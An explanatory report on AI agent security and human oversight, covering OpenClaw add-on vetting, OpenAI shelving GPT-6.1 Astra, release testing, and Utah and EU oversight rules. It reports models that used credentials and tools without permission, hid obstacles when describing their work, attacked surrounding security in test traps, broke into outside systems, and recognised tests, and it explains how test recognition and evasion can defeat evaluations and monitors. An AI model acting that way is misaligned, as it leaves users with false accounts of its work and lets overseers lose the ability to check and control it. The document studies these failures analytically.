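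Vetting add-ons was mainly a problem of volume. Of the skills listed in June, 26,229 dated from March. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 4,400 hours, or 27 people working full-time for the month, and most of OpenClaw's maintainers had other jobs. Users did little of the checking, and about 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills that could be read, 85% contained text suggesting that they used sensitive powers, most often running commands or connecting to the internet. Many useful skills need those powers, so these skills needed checking but were not necessarily dangerous.

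ClawHub uses automated scanners to fill the gap. Xiong and Zhang compared three of them and found that they disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had judged. Two people also labelled a sample drawn from 276 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The best scanner, which uses a language model, found 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought a person should look at, and the worst found 22%. The reviewers also thought a person should look at about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample was small, and a skill could need a closer look without being malicious. The scanners flagged harmless skills too, and in one month ClawHub's moderators closed about 460 appeals from skill authors over mistaken flags. OpenClaw has since added scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent, which will catch more, but someone still has to decide what to do when scanners disagree.

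### Reporting, undoing and standards

OpenClaw's 1,309 security reports went through GitHub's established system for reporting flaws in code. That system has no obvious place for reporting an agent that works as designed but deletes the wrong emails. The public heard about the deleted emails and the dating profile because the owners talked about them. Developers can learn from such stories what can go wrong, but not how often, and they need to know the rate to judge whether a fix has worked.

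Whether an agent's action can be undone depends on what it acted on. A mistaken deletion is only a nuisance if the email service keeps deleted messages for a month, but nobody can recall a resignation letter once the chief executive has read it. Holding outgoing messages for a few minutes would be an easy improvement and would give an owner who is away from the computer some time to react. Owners also need a stop button that works from their phone.

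Formal standards are at an early stage. The NCSC article ties its advice to a baseline security standard for AI systems in general from ETSI, a European standards body. The US standards agency's AI centre helped run the prompt-injection contest and received all its data, which should be useful for writing tests. The OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit set up to look after the project, has convened councils of companies on agent identity, testing and deployment in business. Agreement matters most for identity, because a bank can treat agents differently from their owners only if agents identify themselves in a way the bank recognises. A company that adopts such a scheme gains little until others do, as with freight-car brakes.

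### Whom security held back

Individual users adopted OpenClaw despite security concerns. Steinberger says that many people called it insecure and "People used it anyway". The number of skills nearly doubled after the January warnings. Growth slowed in late spring, but that is weak evidence that security worries were the cause, since the novelty was also wearing off and Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February. Most owners had probably suffered no visible harm, and individuals who accept the risk don't need anyone's permission to use it.

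In March, China's government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing data leaks and unauthorised deletion. Several local governments were meanwhile offering support to companies that built on it, so security concerns held back adoption at banks but not at start-ups.

Large companies fall in between. In February Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus. By May the company was testing an OpenClaw-based product internally, and in June it released Scout to early adopters, with a separate identity, policy checks and audit records. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that security delayed the product. Microsoft had named the problem beforehand and the release included controls aimed at it, but four months is also a normal time to build a product.

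Microsoft waited, at most, until it could limit and record what an agent tricked by prompt injection does. It did not wait for a solution to prompt injection itself, which may never be found. OpenClaw now offers businesses an enterprise version for sensitive environments, but individual owners of the ordinary version still have to switch on the sandbox themselves.

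## Safety tests before a frontier model is released

A laboratory that keeps a model on its own computers can decide not to release it, whereas nobody could stop hobbyists from installing OpenClaw. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people want. Testing held this model back, but customers waited only about two to seven weeks longer for a better one, and its successor had a similar problem with honesty.

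### What GPT-6.1 Astra got wrong

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the launch had been due within days or weeks, and that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls *scope authorization*, meaning that it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

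These faults are worse in combination. Suppose the billing agent can't open a customer's account, finds a colleague's login and uses it without asking. If it then reports only that it has corrected the invoice, its user will probably read nothing else and not learn that the agent used someone else's login.

OpenAI's statement linked the problem to an improvement in the model's persistence, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. An agent has to keep trying after the first error message to be much use, but if it never gives up, it will sometimes get round a barrier that somebody put there on purpose.

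Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI set that bar itself, and it tests its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, so the standard was probably at least partly that a new model should not be less honest or more likely to overstep than the one it replaces.

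OpenAI was also under public pressure. Three days earlier, it had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one incident, agents found developer keys and used them to get Department of Education data, which turned out to be public. The pause was the company's second in three months, according to Condon (2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pressure may have made it easier to shelve the model, but it doesn't account for the two specific faults Jain described.

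### What the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, Sol, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. This suggests that OpenAI had largely dealt with the tendency to overstep.

In two tests of honesty, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, calls this *blocker deception*. For example, an agent asked to summarise a year's sales may hand over a report that looks complete even though it couldn't find the figures for March. OpenAI says that instructions added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but those instructions presumably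 don't help customers who use the model through other software.

The omissions resemble the dishonesty that Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra. They may have been milder or rarer in the new model, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault that it could partly correct with instructions. The two models' scores on the same tests would show which explanation is right.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the system card, lists two other setbacks. OpenAI found that the models had become easier to talk into answering dangerous requests, and partly fixed the problem by adjusting what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing that it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that only matching the older model's alignment scores is a setback, because tests become more misleading over time and the challenge grows. The second reason is convincing, because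 an agent that oversteps in one task out of 1,000 can do more damage when people trust it with bigger tasks.

OpenAI also uses software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but this check becomes less useful as models get better at evading it.

### How long customers waited

GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, so it makes more sense to ask how much longer customers waited for a flagship model better than GPT-6 Astra. The plan was for October and the successor arrived on 17 November, which gives

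1 October to 17 November = 47 days at most

31 October to 17 November = 17 days at least

Zeff's "coming days or weeks" suggests a date early in October, so the wait was probably closer to 47 days. Even so, only about 75 days separated the two flagships, counting from 3 September, the date of GPT-6 Astra's system card. OpenAI also held back only part of the product line. The smaller 6.1 model had evidently reached customers, since Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares the new Sol's prices with those of GPT-6.1 Sol.

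Alignment tests may not be the only reason for the wait, because the training pause that began on 25 September could also have slowed GPT-6.2. Almost four weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming training with stronger defences. That would still be a delay for safety, but the cause would be weak containment during training rather than a failed release test.

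This is good evidence that release testing constrained deployment, because the product was close to launch and had a specific shortfall. There is weaker evidence that OpenAI fixed the shortfall before releasing the next model, since it had dealt with overstepping better than with honesty.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-6.2 Astra was only seven weeks away. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, the newer model scored 5.2 points higher and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the next model were a year away.

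OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra over the summer for a different reason. It was worried about how well the model could break into other people's systems, and it spent the time building protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown on 7 August, 27 days before the system card. The length of the delay can't be worked out from those dates, because it depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model.

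### The steps of a release decision

At OpenAI, a release decision has roughly these steps:

1. Staff test whether the model's abilities cross a *capability threshold*, a level at which the model could help cause severe harm. The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with thresholds called High and Critical.
2. They run alignment tests to find out whether the model obeys restrictions, tells users the truth and stays within its task.
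3. Outside evaluators run tests of their own.
4. The company adds safeguards to match the risks, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, software that blocks misuse, and limits on who gets access.
5. The Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation and the leadership decides.

Crossing a threshold doesn't by itself stop a release. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards and at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. GPT-6.2 Astra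 also reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first OpenAI release to do so.

Testing in this system therefore mostly determines how much protection a model needs. GPT-6.1 Astra was unusual because its faults were in its behaviour, and OpenAI could not deal with them just by restricting who used it.

### Tests that models have outgrown

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known security flaws. Because the model solved every problem, the score doesn't show whether it could solve harder ones. OpenAI also suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. METR has had similar trouble finding tasks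 hard enough to measure the best models.

When an ability test becomes too easy for a model, the company can treat a perfect score as a sign that the model may have crossed the threshold and add safeguards, so the test's limits are not necessarily dangerous. OpenAI did roughly this, after experts had also seen the model break out of a browser's protections and take control of a hardened operating system.

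A perfect score is more likely to mislead on an alignment test, because it looks like good news. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from another cyber test, ExploitGym, into traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests when its usual safeguards were off, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a known fault, but it doesn't rule out faults that the test doesn't cover.

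New kinds of model bring new faults. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways its existing tests had not caught. OpenAI noticed the failures only once its own staff were using the model. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to improve tests, but it only adds a test for a failure after that failure has happened.

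### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra suspected it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when it was set to reason at length, according to Forkast. The true share could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything that shows it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *r* of tests. The testers will measure

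(1 − r) × m

If the model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never in tests it recognises, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 2.9% when it recognises 41.1% of tests. If a later version recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 0.5%. The model would appear almost six times safer even though it treats customers the same way.

This is the worst case, because a model that recognises a test may not behave differently. But the possibility makes GPT-6.2 Astra's similar alignment scores hard to interpret. If the newer model recognises more tests and behaves better when it does, it could get the same scores and still behave worse in real use.

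OpenAI's main answer is *deployment simulation*, in which a new model continues real past conversations instead of invented ones. OpenAI reports that this improved its estimates of how often several earlier models would misbehave, exposed new kinds of misbehaviour before release and made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. The method works best when people use the new model much as they used the old one. Past conversations can't include jobs that nobody would have given to a weaker model, and a more persistent agent is most likely to surprise people on those jobs.

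### Outside evaluators and their time

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists two outside evaluators for alignment, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research. Their alignment findings take up about two of its more than 70 pages. Page count is a poor measure of how much work the evaluators did, but most of the evidence in the document appears to come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the model.

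Outside evaluators also have little time. OpenAI had planned to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra in four to eight weeks, and an outside team would probably have had much less than that, because it needs a nearly finished model to test. Laboratories also rely on the same few evaluators, such as AISI, Apollo and METR, and several companies may want them in the same month.

Outsiders can also find problems after release. According to Condon, the evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. Outside groups don't need the company's permission to find such problems if the agents leave public traces, but they find them too late to affect the release.

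Before release, outsiders depend on people inside the laboratory to explain what a model can do and which tests are worth running. This is partly why a dispute at OpenAI matters. On 9 October, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

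The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

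Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect unreleased models and security details, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. Forkast reports that Korbak voiced public concern about GPT-6 Astra in September, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed him for it. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help, especially if the evaluators agreed to them too.

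### Safeguards, and harm before release

Safeguards have improved, but a company still cannot rely on any one of them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who can keep trying will often get through when 8.5% of attempts succeed, so OpenAI also uses software that looks for misuse across several conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

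Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections could interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the flagged action before the agent continues. This is another permission prompt, but a rare one, so people should be able to judge it better than the hundreds that Claude Code users used to approve.

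A bigger weakness is that tests before release can't prevent harm a model does before it is released. In July, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were not customers' agents, and no decision about a release would have stopped them. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its released products had at the time and found that they would have prevented the attack.

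OpenAI has since moved some checks to an earlier stage. It paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes requiring structured safety documents before laboratories continue any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as in those industries.

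In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI now monitors all internal model use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If these earlier checks work, fewer models should fail just before launch. Delays would then happen during training, where they would be much harder for outsiders to see.

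### Whether competition shortens the wait

The laboratories' policies show that they worry about delaying a release for safety while competitors go ahead. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules, so the clause may change.

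Anthropic went further in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3 dropped the commitment to do this regardless of what rivals did, before any model had forced the company to stop. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and relied more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic still committed to delay development if it was leading the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That argument may be right, but under the new policy, whether Anthropic stops depends partly on how far behind its competitors are.

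In June, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios. A company can want everyone to stop together and still be unwilling to stop alone.

OpenAI made a similar argument on 30 November, when its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them as confidence in safety grows. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the proposal, explains that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind, while under a shared rule each would know what its rivals had to do. The proposal doesn't settle where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass it.

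It does suggest a yardstick, to be used alongside other tests. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has *N* tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability *p*, based on the text before it, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower is better. Perplexity is useful because it changes smoothly and needs no new exam questions each year.

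Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is probably the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory near the limit could therefore keep improving its agents in ways that perplexity would hardly reflect.

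Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same 1,000-character passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If one divides it into 250 tokens, its perplexity is 2⁴, or 16. If the other uses 200 longer tokens, its perplexity is 2⁵, or 32, although it predicts the passage equally well. Companies could fix this by measuring per character, but they would also have to agree on the text and keep it out of training.

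There is no direct evidence that competition shortened OpenAI's wait in the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, but a model that was nearly ready would probably have come out around then anyway. OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without an agreement that its rivals would slow down, so competition doesn't always stop a laboratory from holding back a model. Competition is a stronger reason to doubt that a laboratory would wait for many months, but there is no evidence on that from these cases.

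A shared limit based on perplexity would help with that problem only if perplexity were the right thing to measure. It would not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model's faults were in what it did without permission and what it then told its users. Covering those faults would require shared alignment tests, which are harder to agree on, and models are getting better at recognising such tests.

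## Legal duties of human oversight in Utah and the European Union

OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. A law can impose a standard that the company can't change, but lawmakers and regulators can still relax it. In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI prescribe acne medicine, with doctors checking less of its work as results come in. In July 2026, the European Union postponed its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI by at least a year, largely because the technical standards for meeting them were late.

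### Acne treatment without a doctor's visit

Utah normally lets only licensed people prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such a rule for one company for up to a year if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The state calls this regulatory mitigation and uses it to find out whether the rule should change.

Nolla Health started its one-year pilot on 5 October. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face. The AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels, and can't prescribe pills. Fixed rules called *hard stops* make it refuse some patients or refer them to a clinician, including anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

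ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. (Becker's Hospital Review ends the second stage at the 500th patient, which would make it 400 patients long.)

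The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different terms. Two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage, and the final stage requires a monthly audit of at least 10%. The table uses these terms and assumes one prescription per patient, three minutes per review and an audit of exactly 10%.

| Stage | Review | Reviews per patient | Physician minutes per patient |
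| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 patients | Two physicians, before issue | 2 | 6 |
| Next 500 | One physician, after issue | 1 | 3 |
| Later patients | One physician, after issue, for 10% of cases | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If only one physician reviews each case in the first stage, the review effort doesn't fall in the second. But in the second stage, a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the doctor notices the mistake.

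The final stage matters most to Nolla's business. If a physician costs $150 an hour, a three-minute review costs $7.50, more than one subscription payment. At 0.3 minutes per patient, the review costs 75 cents. Nolla could hardly make money at this subscription price without getting past full review, so it has a good reason to produce the evidence the state wants.

### What 100 or 500 cases can rule out

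As with the prompt-injection tests, a clean record in *n* independent cases puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at roughly 3/n. The exact bound is the error rate *p* that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. With none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6%, or 600 wrong prescriptions among 100,000 patients. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes would mean irritated skin or a treatment that doesn't work, but it would be alarming for heart medicine.

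The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 500 cases puts the bound at 1.2%. Doctors who keep seeing sensible recommendations may well become less attentive, as users of coding agents did with permission prompts.

The state requires at least 95% agreement between Nolla's AI and physicians, and no missed hard stops, before Nolla can advance. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases. A 4% disagreement rate would mean 20 patients in 500, and the rate doesn't show whether the doctors preferred a different cream or thought the AI's choice was harmful.

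The hard-stop requirement, which sounds stricter, can be tested only on patients who should trigger a hard stop. If five of the first 100 patients are in that group and the AI stops all five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. (This uses the full equation because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for such small numbers.) Simulated patients are a better test of hard stops because a tester can create thousands of them. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch.

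Sampling is also poor at finding rare errors. If Nolla treats 1,000 patients a month and makes one serious error, a 10% audit has a one-in-ten chance of including it. Patients' complaints would probably reveal it sooner. Companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the pilot then returns to full physician review, but this can happen only after someone has noticed the harm.

### The earlier pilot and the medical board's objections

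Utah first tried staged review with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the pilot covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The AI can't start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets three stages of physician review. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and those for the next 1,000 after it does. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic's proposal named agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gave no pass mark. Utah did set pass marks for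 Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion needs more than 98% agreement over 250 requests, then 99% over the next 1,000.

Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study, which did not test renewals. TechRepublic also describes an analysis in the medical journal JAMA Health Forum that credited Utah with meaningful guardrails but criticised the limited evidence before deployment and the unresolved questions about accountability.

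On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They feared that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving every refill, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to examine the results.

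The reply answers the immediate safety concern well, but it doesn't resolve the board's main worry, which was whether the AI should later act without approval. The state has since removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, and arranged for outsiders to check Doctronic's data. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office.

The most useful change is that each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before its review can loosen. Under the original terms, the pilot could leave its first stage after 250 cases in total, little more than one for each drug. If ten of those cases had involved blood thinners and all ten had gone well, the error rate for blood thinners could still have been as high as 26%. If all 250 cases in a group go well, that upper bound falls to 1.2%. The drug list has nine classes, so if the state uses those as the groups, physicians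 will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on a status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them later.

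The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is a better comparison than a fixed pass mark because two good doctors won't always make the same choice. It would still miss mistakes that the AI and the doctors share.

Accountability remains awkward because a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, even when that physician hasn't seen it. The AI office says licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are unchanged, but in the Doctronic agreement the state agrees not to discipline a physician simply for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI authorised. Patients can still sue, and the Nolla contract (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) forbids the company to disclaim liability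 for medical harm in its terms of service.

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration before launch. Utah says its pilots don't interfere with the agency's authority, but that doesn't answer her question.

Physician review did constrain Doctronic's AI at first, because the AI could not send a renewal to a pharmacy by itself during the first stage. That stage was still under way in late April, more than three months after launch. Weak demand could also explain its length, since the stage lasts until enough patients have used the service. In later stages, the AI takes over most of the physicians' work, with sampling to check whether it still performs well enough.

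### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a more general approach. Under Article 14, a company that develops a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
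- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, much like Utah's two physicians.

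The Act requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A company could provide a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, and still have a reviewer who approves nearly everything. Utah's pass marks have a similar gap, because they measure how well the AI agrees with physicians but not how carefully the physicians review its work.

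AI can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Some systems are products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts and many medical devices, or are safety parts of such products. Others are used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, unless they profile people.

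### Which agents the duties would cover

Most coding and email agents fall outside these categories. A billing agent that repairs software would not be high-risk unless the company also used it to judge customers' creditworthiness. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose also takes on the developer's duties. A small firm that used OpenClaw to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for the system's design, documentation and testing, probably without realising it.

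Agents also make some of the duties harder to meet. A recruiter can easily override a score that the system only displays. But a recruiting agent might read 400 applications, rank them and begin sending rejections. If someone stops it after 150 emails, the company has to find out who received them and can't take them back. Stopping in a safe state would require planning, such as holding all the emails until a person has checked the ranking.

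Nolla's acne system would probably count as a medical device in Europe, which would make it high-risk under the product rules. Article 14's oversight duty would not by itself require a doctor to approve each prescription, although medical law might.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

Sheppard's *Healthy AI*, a law firm's review of 2025, gives the original timetable, in which most high-risk duties would apply from 2 August 2026 and some from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, delayed the duties by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for products, to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

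The main reason was the technical standards. The Act specifies what a system must achieve, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC work out how companies can show that they have achieved it. The standards are voluntary, but once the EU has officially recognised one, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, the company has to decide for itself what "effectively overseen" means, and a regulator may disagree.

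The European Commission requested the standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The drafting committees missed that deadline, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by late 2026. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and many member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

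In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules would hold back European AI. The Commission at first ruled out any delay, but proposed one that November. Under its proposal, the duties would have started some months after it confirmed that standards were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for.

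In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations called the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital rules the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Opponents of the delay argued that it rewarded companies that had not prepared and left people exposed to faulty decisions about jobs, benefits and policing. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually make theirs comply. Opponents therefore also argued that the delay lets companies sell more systems that may never have to meet the new rules.

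Industry's case for delay is strongest for the technical duties. A small developer can't easily prove that its system is accurate and robust enough when there is no agreed way to measure this. The case is weaker for parts of human oversight, since an employer doesn't need a European standard to give a trained person the authority to overrule a CV-screening tool. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for the duty to assign such a person and postponed the rest.

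Some protections apply in the meantime. The Act has banned certain uses, such as social scoring, since February 2025, and developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. According to Sheppard, these developers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and, for models that pose systemic risk, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Older data protection law also gives people some rights against fully automated decisions. For example, someone refused credit by an automated system can often demand that a person step in. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be a fully automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But the right to demand human intervention generally helps after a decision, while Article 14 is meant to make mistakes less likely beforehand.

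### Who bears the cost of waiting

In Utah, Nolla has to keep paying physicians to review every prescription until it can show enough agreement with them. In the EU, lawmakers temporarily lifted the restriction because the standards were missing, so job applicants and others whom the systems assess bear the risk. American railroads also received extra time to fit automatic couplers, but they could already buy the equipment.

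The two approaches also give companies different incentives. Nolla gains by producing evidence quickly, while a European company that dislikes the oversight rules gains when the standards are late. People from such companies help to draft those standards. This can matter even if nobody stalls on purpose, because a committee with little to lose from a delay is less likely to hurry.

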